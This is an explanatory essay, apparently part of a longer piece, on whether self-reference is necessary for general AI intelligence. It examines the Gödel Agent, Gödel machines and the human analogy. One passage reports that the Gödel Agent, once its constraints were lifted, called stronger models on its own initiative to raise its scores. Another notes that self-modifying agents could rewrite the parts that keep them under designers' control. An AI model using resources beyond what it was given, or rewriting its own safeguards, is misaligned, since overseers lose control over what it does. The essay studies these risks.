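# Is self-reference necessary for general intelligence in AI agents? The argument, the human analogy and the objections

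## What does it mean to say that a general AI agent must be self-referential?

In AI research, self-reference is a system's ability to analyse and modify itself, including the parts that do the analysing and modifying. A Go program that gets stronger by playing against itself lacks this ability if its rule for learning from games stays as the programmers wrote it, but would have it if it could also inspect that rule and write a better one. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, trace the idea from I. J. Good, who speculated in 1966 about machines that design more capable successors, to the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber (a co-author of the survey) proposed in 2003. This theoretical program rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help.

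Some researchers now hold that an AI agent cannot reach general intelligence without self-reference. The best-known statement of this view is *Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2025. Yin and colleagues built a program that edits its own code while it runs. They call self-reference "foundational and indispensable" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and expect future agents to be "inherently" self-referential.

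Yin and colleagues support the claim partly by comparing such agents with people, who train their own brains and bodies. They also argue that human designers fix some part of every ordinary agent, so the agent may miss the best design because no human thought of it. On their project page, they concede that systems able to fundamentally redesign their own architectures are still far off. Their claim concerns what a general agent would need, and its truth depends a good deal on how one defines "self-reference", "indispensable" and "general intelligence".

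### The parts of an agent

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Training sets the numbers inside it, called weights. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal, such as fixing a bug or booking a flight. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that writes its prompts, stores its memory, runs its tools and determines what happens next. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness and describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

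Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, is an everyday example. Each session starts with an empty context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, two things carry over between sessions: instruction files that the user writes, and notes that the assistant writes for itself based on the user's corrections and preferences. A programmer who has twice told it to run the tests before finishing may find that it does so unprompted the next day, because it saved a note. The user can also ask the assistant to check its instruction files for outdated or contradictory advice. It then proposes edits, and Anthropic states that no file changes until the user tells the assistant to apply them.

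The model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay the same while the agent works, and only text in the scaffold changes. Still, the assistant edits some of the instructions that it will later follow, which is a modest case of a system acting on itself. To meet Yin and colleagues' definition, it would also have to be able to rewrite the audit, the note-loading program and, arguably, the step at which the user approves the edits.

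### Talking about oneself, describing oneself, changing oneself

People use the word "self-reference" for at least three abilities, and an AI system can have one without the others.

Any current chatbot can talk about itself, for example by explaining that it is a language model or saying that it is unsure of an answer. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) regard most such talk as "self-narration", because the training text is full of people and earlier AI systems expressing doubt in similar situations, and the model reproduces the pattern. They reserve the word "introspection" for cases where a system learns about its internal states in a way that is more reliable, or takes fewer resources, than any method available to an outside observer. The experiments they review give conflicting evidence on whether language models ever do this.

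A system can hold a description of itself. The simplest example is a quine, a short program whose output is its own source code. It contains a template of itself and an instruction to fill in the template with a copy of the template. A quine has a complete description of itself but only prints it. An agent that opens the file containing its own source code also has a description of itself, and Yin and colleagues mean only this by their agent's "self-awareness". In a footnote, they define the term as the ability to read one's own code and files, and disclaim any philosophical sense of consciousness. They leave for future research whether an agent could become aware of its own existence or would only study itself as an outside observer might. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) similarly uses "functional self-awareness" as an umbrella term for abilities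 that one can test separately, and does not count fluent self-description as evidence of consciousness.

Finally, a system can change itself, though in its simplest form this too is unimpressive. A polymorphic computer virus alters its own code as it spreads, which helps it escape detection but doesn't make it more intelligent.

In the claim about general intelligence, self-reference means both self-description and self-modification. The agent must be able to read itself in order to change itself, including the parts that do the reading and changing. When such changes also make the agent better at improving itself, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. The agent does not have to talk about itself, and a chatbot that does so fluently still doesn't meet the definition if it cannot modify itself.

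This leaves open how much of the system counts as "itself". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that the Gödel Agent rewrites its scaffold but not the model that the scaffold calls, and conclude that its self-modification is only partial. Yin and colleagues list letting the agent fine-tune its own language model as a direction for future work. If "itself" includes the model's weights, the Gödel Agent lacks the property that its designers call indispensable. If "itself" means only the scaffold, the Gödel Agent qualifies, but most of what such an agent knows and can do is in the weights, so it is harder to see why general intelligence should depend on the ability to edit the code around them.

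### Useful, sufficient or necessary

"Indispensable" is a strong word, and much of the evidence that people offer for the claim supports something weaker.

The weakest version of the claim is that self-reference is useful, meaning that an agent does better if it can rewrite itself. Comparative experiments can support this directly. On four benchmarks of reading, mathematics, general knowledge and science, the Gödel Agent scored higher than hand-designed agents built on the same kind of model. That is a reason to build self-referential agents, but it does not show that an agent must be self-referential to reach the same ability.

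The Gödel Agent is a counterexample to the bolder claim that self-reference is sufficient, so that any agent able to rewrite itself would eventually become general, at least over the length of run anyone has tried. It is fully self-referential by its designers' definition, yet with the older model GPT-3.5 it correctly answered 34.9% of the graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark, where guessing among the four options would yield about 25%. Yin and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits what the agent can invent, and they expect better models to lead to better self-modifications.

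Calling self-reference necessary, or "indispensable", means that no agent without it could be generally intelligent. Successful self-rewriting agents can't establish this claim, however many there are, because a general agent without self-reference might still be possible, and one such agent would refute it. Defenders of the claim therefore need to argue from principle that something about generality requires self-reference.

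Other researchers make similar-sounding claims but are more careful about what self-reference is necessary for. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that introspection, which in their formal model means that a program can simulate its own operation, is a candidate necessary condition for complete and autonomous recursive self-improvement. They do not say that a system needs it to be good at physics or law. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, hold that a system must be self-referential to modify any part of itself without being constrained by its initial design. Ren and colleagues call self-improvement "inherently self-referential", which makes the connection almost a matter of definition. One could accept all of these claims and still reject that of Yin and colleagues. Even if an agent needs self-reference to improve every part of itself, it follows that it needs self-reference to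 be generally intelligent only if general intelligence requires the ability to improve every part of oneself, which is far from obvious.

### Built in, or a by-product of training

Designers can build self-reference into a system, as Yin and colleagues did when they gave their agent functions for reading and rewriting its own code. It can also appear unplanned, when a model trained for general purposes turns out to have some understanding of itself.

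The computer scientist Scott Aaronson relies on this distinction. Many readers of Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* came away believing that the secret of intelligence was "strange loops", structures that refer back to themselves. Aaronson was one of them, but he now thinks the idea was wrong, as he explains in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026). Today's AI systems can discuss themselves, and self-reference in general, better than most people, yet nobody had to build that ability into the network, the training process or the hardware. It came from the same training that taught the models about plate tectonics and Pokémon. He accepts that an admirer of Hofstadter could reply that a strange loop emerges inside the model by itself, but doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up on the book would find this a useful way to think about language models.

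Experiments give some support to the idea that self-knowledge can arise unplanned. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 500 questions so that fifty arbitrary labels would appear as the first or second word of its answers. The model then became better at picking the right label when asked what its first or second word was likely to be, although the training had included no questions of that kind. This is a thin sort of self-prediction, since the model may simply have linked each question with a label and retrieved the link when the question was reworded. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that introspective ability was greatest in the most capable models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and suggests that general improvements in intelligence help introspection. Further training also mattered, as some older models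 did better in versions that developers had trained not to refuse such exercises.

If that reading is right, self-knowledge depends on general ability, which is the reverse of what "foundational" suggests. The same could hold for self-modification. Aaronson observes that computers can run programs that take their own code as input, and that no engineer had to add this feature, because it follows from a computer's ability to run any program. Similarly, an agent skilled enough to edit any large program can edit its own, provided that someone gives it access to the files. Every general agent would then be potentially self-referential, and in a thin sense there would be no general intelligence without self-reference. But self-reference would be a consequence of generality and would not help agents achieve it. For Yin and colleagues' claim to guide the design of agents, self-reference has to be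 something agents need before they can become general.

### Two senses of general intelligence

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns decision-makers that AGI is a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold. One distinction among these concepts matters most for the claim about self-reference.

General intelligence ordinarily means the ability to do most intellectual tasks at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes testing AI systems with the test batteries psychologists use on people. These tests measure abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception. A system that did well on all of them would pass even if it could not read its own source code. Lasting memory does require something in the system to change, but an assistant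 that leaves itself notes already changes in this way, though its procedure for taking notes stays fixed.

A stricter sense also requires an agent to improve its own abilities in an open-ended way. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition that requires an AGI to be able to improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I* (2025) goes further and requires the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge. One of its requirements is that a system be able to create, modify or delete its own policies and objectives. Some definitions fall in between. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 that general systems should be able to perform "metacognitive" tasks such as learning new skills, which requires some self-monitoring but no rewriting of code.

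The claim that self-reference is indispensable is much more plausible in the stricter sense of general intelligence, because the definition already contains part of the conclusion. If a general intelligence must by definition be able to change its own policies and goals, then it must be able to change itself. But the definition does not show that it must also be able to rewrite its learning procedure, as Yin and colleagues claim. A system could go on acquiring knowledge and skills indefinitely through a procedure that it never changes, unless any fixed procedure eventually reaches a limit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue something like this when they say that a system with a fixed improver can improve only within the boundaries set by the improver's design. Their argument leaves open whether those boundaries are tight enough to exclude general intelligence. In the ordinary sense of the term,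 the definition does not require a system to change itself, so the claim depends entirely on what AI systems can do without rewriting themselves.

### Two objections

One objection is that a general AI agent need not be self-referential. Aaronson holds that AI systems already outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that they reached that level without built-in self-reference.

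Acting on the claim is also dangerous, because an agent that can rewrite any part of itself can rewrite the parts that keep it within its designers' control. Yin and colleagues write that fully self-modifying agents will require human oversight, and that it may become necessary to limit what such agents can change. Such a limit is a part of the system that the agent cannot rewrite. If full self-reference were indispensable, every safeguard of this kind would make the agent somewhat less general, but if the claim is false, designers could keep the safeguards without giving up anything essential.

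## How does an agent read and rewrite its own code?

A program can read and rewrite its own code quite easily, but deciding which rewrites to keep is much harder. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, accepts a rewrite only after proving that it will be an improvement. The Gödel Agent, which people have run, uses a language model to propose a rewrite and then measures the result on sample problems.

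### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs once, for T time steps, and receives rewards along the way. Its goal is to maximise the expected total reward over its remaining time. A utility function, u, expresses this goal mathematically and counts time spent searching for improvements against this total.

The machine's initial software has two main parts, which run side by side. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself. Bas Steunebrink worked on an implementation in Schmidhuber's group. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, he also describes a scheduler that divides computing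 time between the two parts. The proof searcher can rewrite the scheduler too.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements the machine takes as given. They describe how the hardware gets from one step to the next, which events bring rewards or penalties, what the designers know about the environment, the utility function, and the machine's own initial code. Quines show that code can contain a complete description of itself. The searcher then runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation of the machine's current state, so they cannot add an invalid step.

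Along with a proof, the searcher produces a candidate program, called the switchprog, that would rewrite the machine's code. The statement it has to prove is the target theorem:

u(run the switchprog at time t₁) > u(carry on with the current code at time t₁)

The theorem refers to a specific time t₁ because checking a proof takes time, and the comparison must hold at the moment of the switch. Once the machine has a proof, it runs the switchprog, which can overwrite everything except a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

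"Carry on with the current code" includes continuing to search for proofs, and therefore any better rewrite that the searcher might find later. Suppose the machine finds a rewrite that would make the problem solver twice as fast but delete the proof searcher, and that another hour of searching would turn up a rewrite that makes the solver a hundred times faster. If the machine has years left to run, waiting is worth more than switching now. The target theorem is then false, and a machine whose axioms are true cannot prove it.

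Schmidhuber calls a proved switch "globally optimal" in the sense that switching now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find anything else. This guarantee is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial search method, so another machine might still do better. The machine needs no separate procedure for evaluating how it judges rewrites, because a proof that a rewrite is useful already accounts for that rewrite's effects on all later ones.

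A Gödel machine can also rewrite itself so that it is no longer self-referential. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action as fast as possible. In such an environment, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. In his theory, self-reference helps a machine find the best program for its situation, but that program need not be self-referential.

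### Why nobody could run one usefully

Some proofs that a change is useful are short. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. It may be easy to prove that the speedup is worth the negligible time the change takes, without calculating the exact utility of making the change or of leaving the code as it is.

Most useful changes are harder to prove beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a test-running tool to a coding agent. Even if the tool seems sure to help and suits one setup, it may confuse the agent in another, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. They conclude that proving such a change beneficial is impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system. A better theorem prover would not be enough, because it would also need axioms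 that imply how the agent will behave on future tasks, and nobody has such axioms for a language model.

The search could also take a very long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries all possible proof-writing programs and gives each a share of time proportional to a probability fixed in advance. If some fast program can write the required proof, the searcher will find the proof within a constant multiple of that program's running time, but the constant can be enormous. With 32 equally likely instructions, a program of 100 instructions has a probability of about 1 in 10^150, so the search could take about 10^150 times as long as running that program alone. The machine can replace its searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow searcher has found a proof that the replacement is worthwhile. Schmidhuber left open which theorems designers should supply as extra axioms to give the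 machine a head start.

Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine would miss some good rewrites. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine cannot make any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". This reply underrates testing, because engineers seldom prove that a change to a program will help. Instead, they try it and keep it if it works.

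Schmidhuber himself had used tests in the 1990s, when he and others developed the success-story algorithm, as Ren and colleagues recount. The algorithm let a learning system modify itself, periodically checked the results, and undid any modification that had not led to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, because a record of past success does not prove that a change was the best available.

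By 2013, Steunebrink regarded the problem of giving a program access to itself as solved. His programming system, Sleight, let a running program inspect and change its own internal state at about 50 million points per second on an average desktop computer. The proofs remained a problem because theorem proving normally assumes that the thing being reasoned about doesn't change, whereas here the prover had to reason about running code that included itself. Steunebrink also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true, which makes it hard for a machine to justify trusting a successor that relies on equally strong proofs.

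According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible implementation of the Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived. These agents are not Gödel machines in Schmidhuber's sense because, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out, practical systems rely on statistical evidence instead of guaranteed proof.

### How the Gödel Agent works

Yin and colleagues kept the self-rewriting but dropped the proofs. They describe an agent as a policy and a learning algorithm. The policy, π, is the agent's procedure for solving a task, such as a prompt that asks a language model to reason step by step. The learning algorithm, I, changes the policy in response to a score, r, from an evaluator, U.

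A hand-designed agent has a policy but no learning algorithm, so it keeps using the same policy however badly it does. A meta-learning agent improves its policy by a fixed rule:

π(t+1) = I(π(t), r(t))

Here t counts the rounds of improvement. The policy changes each round, but I stays as its designers wrote it. Meta Agent Search, which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced in 2024, works like this. Its meta agent writes new task agents, tests them and uses the results to write better ones, but never rewrites itself.

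In the Gödel Agent, the learning algorithm also produces its own replacement:

π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)(π(t), I(t), r(t), g)

The current learning algorithm takes in the policy, its own code, the latest score and a goal, g, such as solving maths problems as accurately as possible. It returns a new policy and a new learning algorithm, which takes over in the next round. For example, a learning algorithm that looks only at the overall score might write a successor that also reads error messages and so could find faults in the policy that the original would have missed. (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang try to settle with a proof whether a system must have this form to improve all its parts.) The designers supply the evaluator and the goal, and the learning algorithm replaces neither, so the agent's standard of improvement comes from outside.

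The program starts with a main function that sends the language model the agent's code, the latest score and the goal. The model replies with a list of actions, which the program carries out. Four kinds are essential:

- Inspect self: read the current code of the policy and the learning algorithm.
- Interact: run the policy on sample problems and obtain a score.
- Update self: replace some of the code with new code that the model has written.
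- Continue: call the main function again, so that the model can choose further actions.

The agent can change these actions or add new ones, because their code is part of what it can edit.

The agent edits itself while running by using a technique called monkey patching. A running Python program keeps its functions in memory under names, and it can attach new code to an existing name at any time. The agent's policy is a function called "solver". If the agent attaches new code to that name, the next call to "solver" runs the new version without a restart.

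The main function is harder to replace because it is running when the change happens. An ordinary loop would keep running the old code, so Yin and colleagues made the function recursive, meaning it calls itself. The old version finishes its current actions, and the next call uses the new code.

Steunebrink had warned about this kind of editing because a program that modifies itself directly, instead of modifying a copy, may be unable to undo the change and could disable itself. Yin and colleagues added some protection. If an action causes an error, the agent abandons the rest of its list and passes the error message to the next round. They also gave the agent tools to run code, call language models and reason before acting.

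Yin and colleagues wanted to remove the influence of human design, but much of it remains. The agent's standing instructions don't mention the particular task, but they tell it not to change any function's interface. They also suggest techniques to explore, including debate between language models, stepping back to general principles, and assigning roles to the model. Researchers had already published all of these, and Yin and colleagues used versions of them as hand-designed competitors in their tests.

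Although the agent was free to abandon human designs, the policies it arrived at also mostly recombined familiar techniques. For reading comprehension, it asked the language model to answer as a reasoning expert, a mathematical reasoning expert and a historical context analyst, then chose the most common answer.

### A run on the Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8 ÷ 8) × 4.

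In one run on the Game of 24, where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers, the Gödel Agent started with a policy that gave a language model the rules and prompted it to reason step by step. Six attempts to improve this policy failed. The agent then removed the call to the language model and wrote a search program instead, and accuracy rose to 100%. The program combines two of the numbers with one of the four arithmetic operations, then repeats this with the result and the remaining numbers until only one number is left. If that number isn't 24, the program goes back and tries another combination. There are only 9,216 ways to make these choices, so a computer can check them all almost instantly.

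The agent could not have found this solution by only rewording its prompt; it had to be able to replace the whole policy. But it did not need to replace its learning algorithm, because a fixed meta agent that writes policies as code could have written the same search program.

Yin and colleagues also write that the agent did not outperform Tree of Thought, a human-designed method in which a language model explores several partial solutions and pursues the promising ones. That remark concerns a set of runs that compared starting policies, not the runs behind the 100% result. Agents that began with weak prompts improved the most but still did no better than the results with Tree of Thought. On their project page, Yin and colleagues describe this comparison as a rise from 4% to 78%.

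In several runs, the agent kept the language model and refined how it used the model. Checking the answers with code raised performance by over 10% in one such run, and trying again with additional data raised it by more than 15%. The agent also changed how it improves itself by making its learning algorithm analyse errors in more detail, keep better logs and run some of the work in parallel. Yin and colleagues did not measure how much these changes contributed to the final score or report how often the agent switched to a search program. The 100% run therefore shows that the agent can abandon a poor approach, but not that it does so reliably.

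Abandoning the language model can also be a mistake. In one run on MGSM, a set of maths word problems in several languages, the policy at the sixth iteration picked out the whole numbers in the text. It added them if it found the English word "sum" or "total", subtracted or multiplied them for a few other keywords, and returned 0 if it recognised none. Such a program would fail on most word problems that take more than one step. By the fourteenth iteration the agent had returned to prompting a language model, and by the twentieth its code contained a nonsensical comment about building "a rabbit-proof syntax tactline".

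### Scores and failures

Yin and colleagues tested the agent on four benchmarks: DROP for reading, MGSM for maths, MMLU for general knowledge and GPQA for science. On each one, the agent started with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and went through six independent improvement cycles of up to 30 iterations. It received feedback on 128 questions (32 for GPQA), and the researchers then tested the improved policy on 800 others (166 for GPQA).

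The experiments date from 2024, and newer models have long surpassed the ones they used, so the comparisons between methods are more informative than the absolute scores.

| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent, GPT-3.5 answering | Gödel Agent, no constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1 score) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| MGSM (% correct) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 | 90.6 |
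| MMLU (% correct) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 70.9 | 87.9 |
| GPQA (% correct) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 34.9 | 55.7 |

In the results labeled "GPT-3.5 answering", GPT-3.5 answered the test questions, but the Gödel Agent itself ran on GPT-4o, a stronger model, according to an appendix to the paper. GPT-4o rewrote the code, and GPT-3.5 followed the resulting policies. The experiment therefore shows how much a strong model can improve a weaker one's results by redesigning the scaffold around it, not that GPT-3.5 can improve itself.

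It also gives little evidence of whether GPT-4o became better at rewriting code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues object that a Gödel Agent that does better on the test tasks isn't necessarily better at improving itself. A policy that gets GPT-3.5 to check its arithmetic doesn't help GPT-4o edit a Python function. They built their own later agent around programming tasks, so that it would use the same skill to do the tasks and to improve itself.

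The Gödel Agent and Meta Agent Search both did much better than the hand-designed agents on DROP and MGSM. Meta Agent Search achieved most of that gain with a fixed meta agent. The Gödel Agent clearly beat it only on MGSM, by 10.8 percentage points. On MMLU and GPQA, the differences were well within the margins of error of about three points, and on DROP the margins just overlapped. The Gödel Agent was also cheaper, at about $15 for a full run of 30 improvements, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search.

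Even the Gödel Agent's lead over Meta Agent Search on MGSM may not be due to self-reference. The two systems had different prompts and tools, and Yin and colleagues took the scores for Meta Agent Search from the earlier paper. A more direct test would compare the Gödel Agent with a copy that could rewrite its policy but not its learning algorithm. Yin and colleagues did not run this test, but they did compare the agent with 30 independent attempts based on the same starting prompt. Those attempts stayed at around 30% on MGSM while the agent's score climbed. Feedback from earlier attempts evidently helped the agent, but a fixed learning algorithm can use such feedback too.

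Yin and colleagues also removed the agent's four extra tools one at a time and measured the effect on MGSM. The score fell from 64.2% to 50.8% when the agent could not reason before acting, and to 49.4% without error handling. Both scores are below Meta Agent Search's 53.4%, so the agent's lead depended on these two human-designed features. In principle, a self-referential agent could have written replacements for them, but this one did not make up the loss. Removing the tools for running code and calling language models lowered the score less, to 57.1% and 60.4%, which Yin and colleagues explain by noting that the agent could write these functions itself.

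The agent's score dropped temporarily in 92 of 100 optimisation trials on MGSM, and 14 trials ended with a worse policy than the one the agent started with. In four trials, the program terminated unexpectedly, typically because the agent had damaged the code it used to improve itself, a danger Steunebrink described in 2013.

Most trials still ended with an improvement, since the agent could see its score fall and then restore an earlier version or try something else. The project page describes a cycle in which the agent keeps improvements and rolls back regressions. But the published algorithm doesn't enforce this. The language model chooses when to test a change and whether to undo it. The success-story algorithm undid unsuccessful changes automatically. *POLARIS*, a later Gödel agent for small language models, makes small patches that people can audit and applies conservative checks. If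 its axioms were correct, a true Gödel machine would never make a change that lowered its expected utility, but it might run for a very long time without finding any change it could prove useful.

### Calling a stronger model

The last column of the table shows the agent's scores after Yin and colleagues lifted the constraints they had imposed for a fair comparison. The scores rose from 64.2% to 90.6% on MGSM and from 34.9% to 55.7% on GPQA. They found that this was mainly because the agent, on some tasks, made "spontaneous requests for assistance" to more powerful models such as GPT-4o.

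The agent's instructions had encouraged it to consult language models when refining its code, and it had a function for calling them. But according to Yin and colleagues, it was the agent's own idea to use stronger models on the tasks. This was a sensible way to get more answers right, and the evaluator, which counted only correct answers, rewarded it just as it would have rewarded a better method.

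Most of the gain on GPQA, a set of science questions, came from access to a better model rather than from the agent's improvements to the scaffold around GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored 29.2% when prompted to reason step by step, and the agent's redesigned policy raised this by 5.7 points. Lifting the constraints, which let the agent use the better model, added another 20.8 points.

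## How far does the analogy with human self-reference hold?

Yin and colleagues call self-reference indispensable because of a comparison between people and agents, which they set out in a small table towards the end of their paper. In slightly simpler words, it reads:

| | Person | Self-referential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Part that thinks | Brain | Language model |
| Part that perceives and acts | Body | Code and tools |
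| Way of improving | People train their brains and bodies | Agents modify their code, and even the language model |
| Question about self-awareness | Can the brain recognise itself as a brain? | Can the language model understand that it is part of the code that changes? |

They write that this analogy "inspired" their belief, and they do not spell out the steps in between. To get from the table to the conclusion, one needs something like the following argument:

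1. People are generally intelligent.
2. People are self-referential, because they train their own brains and bodies.
3. People could not be generally intelligent if they were not self-referential.
4. Whatever general intelligence requires in people, it requires in every possible agent.
5. Therefore, every generally intelligent agent must be self-referential.

People are generally intelligent in the ordinary sense, since human ability sets the standard. The table also gives a reason to think that people are self-referential in some way, but no reason to think that their intelligence depends on this or that what holds for people holds for every agent. The argument also works only if "self-referential" means the same thing throughout. In the conclusion, it means able to analyse and rewrite oneself, including the parts that do the rewriting. Training one's brain may be a much weaker ability.

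Yin and colleagues may have meant the comparison as motivation rather than proof. But it is the only reason they give in the passage where they call self-reference indispensable, so each row is worth checking.

### Where the parts don't line up

A language model is like a brain in that it does the agent's reasoning, but a brain changes as it works. Someone who walks to a new office on Monday can find it again on Tuesday because the walk left a trace in the brain. A frozen language model is the same after ten thousand tasks as it was before the first, so anything the agent remembers from them is stored in the scaffold.

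The scaffold is not much like a body, either. Some parts of it resemble senses and limbs, such as the tools for reading files and running commands. But the Gödel Agent's code also contains its policy for solving problems and the learning algorithm that improves this policy, and a person's equivalents of both are in the brain. If the code corresponds to the body, a change to the learning algorithm has to count as a change to the body.

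This makes the row on self-improvement misleading, because the table compares what people can do now with what a future agent might do. People already train their brains, whereas the Gödel Agent could not modify its language model. Some other systems do change weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang sort self-improving systems by what they modify: prompts, stored memories and skills, weights, or scaffold code. Their example for weights is GENOME, which applies an evolutionary method to small sets of added weights.

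### What people can change about themselves

People do physically change their brains. When a pianist practises scales, some connections between her neurons become stronger. She chooses the exercise, but she doesn't inspect the connections or decide which to strengthen. Learning mechanisms that she did not design determine which ones change. In this respect she resembles a Go program with a fixed learning rule, which is not self-referential by Yin and colleagues' definition.

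The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed these limits in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), long before language-model agents existed. He observes that people can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons. For example, a person can remember a birthday party, but not the hippocampus (a brain structure involved in memory) storing it. According to Yudkowsky, people also cannot observe or deliberately adjust how the brain allocates attention, forms memories and reinforces skills. He jokes that if people could edit their own source code, they would make themselves enjoy the treadmill and feel less bored when doing their taxes.

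He overstates this somewhat. People can decide to concentrate, and they can repeat a phone number until they remember it. But they influence attention and memory only indirectly, and cannot access the underlying processes and replace them.

People also don't build their own learning mechanisms. Yudkowsky argues that evolution makes any complex biological mechanism nearly universal within a species, because many genes must work together to produce it. If an eye needed five genes, and each independently occurred in 20% of the population, only one person in 3,125 would be born with a complete eye. The same reasoning suggests that people inherit roughly the same basic machinery for learning and differ mainly in what they learn with it.

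In Yin and colleagues' terms, a person's knowledge and skills are the policy, and the inherited machinery is the learning algorithm. An adult who learns Spanish is like a meta-learning agent because the policy changes while the learning algorithm stays fixed.

An obvious objection is that people also learn how to learn. A student who gives up rereading her notes and starts testing herself has changed how she learns, and she may have done so after studying her own exam results. This is a kind of self-reference. But people can revise only the upper layers of their learning procedure, such as habits and techniques, and not the lowest layer, the way neurons change with experience.

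The Gödel Agent has a similar limit, since it can revise its methods but not the model it runs on. The analogy with people is therefore closer than the table suggests, but it holds between two systems that can each rewrite only part of themselves.

If people cannot rewrite all of themselves, they are evidence against the claim that a general agent must be able to. They are generally intelligent by the usual definition, yet they learn through a mechanism that they can neither read nor replace. One such example is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Drugs and surgery that act directly on the brain do not change this, because they act crudely and people were generally intelligent for thousands of years before they had either.

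### Could culture supply the missing part?

A defender of the claim can reply that the comparison should include more than a lone brain. People achieve what they do with the help of language, writing, mathematics, instruments and one another, and they can change all of these.

J. Storrs Hall gives the best version of this reply in *Self-improving AI* (2007), although he was writing about a slightly different question. He asked whether there is a level of ability, which he called universality, at which a learning system can improve itself without limit, and whether people have reached it.

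Hall notes that individual people do not experience runaway self-improvement. Children learn quickly but in well-defined phases, as with language, and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. He compares people with chimpanzees, which learn a good deal but will never build even a chimp-level AI, no matter how long they work on it.

An individual is slow to commit things to long-term memory, can hold only so much, grows old and dies. The scientific community has none of these limits, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. It can also recover from mistakes that trap individuals. Any efficient learner has to favour some kinds of explanation over others, and a single scientist may favour the wrong kind for a lifetime. Members of a community favour many different kinds, so someone may find an approach that works even if most of the field rejects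 it at first, as happened with Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift.

Scientists also study and replace their own methods. The controlled trial, the significance test and peer review all began as proposals for improving research, and researchers now use research methods to criticise and revise them. If one treats the scientific community as the agent, it seems to have a learning procedure that it can examine and rewrite, which the individual lacks.

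Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. He agrees that human knowledge has grown at an accelerating rate, but points out that this happened with "essentially constant brainware". He calls such a process weakly self-improving. An improver of roughly constant ability, the human brain, works on a growing stock of knowledge, and progress accelerates because each discovery makes others easier. In a strongly self-improving process, the growing stock would also make the improver itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky holds that no known natural process is analogous to full self-improvement of this second kind.

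They disagree partly about what counts as the improver. If it is only the brain, it has hardly changed since the Stone Age. If it also includes people's methods, a statistician with a computer is a better improver than a medieval scholar. The second description seems fairer, because better methods help people find still better ones, but even then a large part of the improver is fixed.

Culture therefore supports only a weaker version of the claim, that a system may need to revise its methods to keep making discoveries indefinitely. It doesn't suggest that the system must be able to rewrite everything, since science has come this far without anyone rewriting the brain. The closest equivalent in AI is a frozen language model with notes, tools and procedures that can change.

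The reply also moves self-reference from the individual to the group. If a community can supply it, no single agent needs it, and a general agent could have a fixed design while others revised its methods. Hall concluded that AI systems would need to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before unlimited feedback was possible.

Whether the human analogy supports the claim that self-reference is necessary depends on the sense of general intelligence. A well-educated adult who never invents a new way of learning is still generally intelligent in the ordinary sense, so the individual case counts against the claim. In the stricter sense, which requires open-ended growth, the history of science is more relevant and gives the claim some support. But it is a single case, and no one can rerun it with research methods held constant to see how far knowledge would have grown.

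### How well people know their own minds

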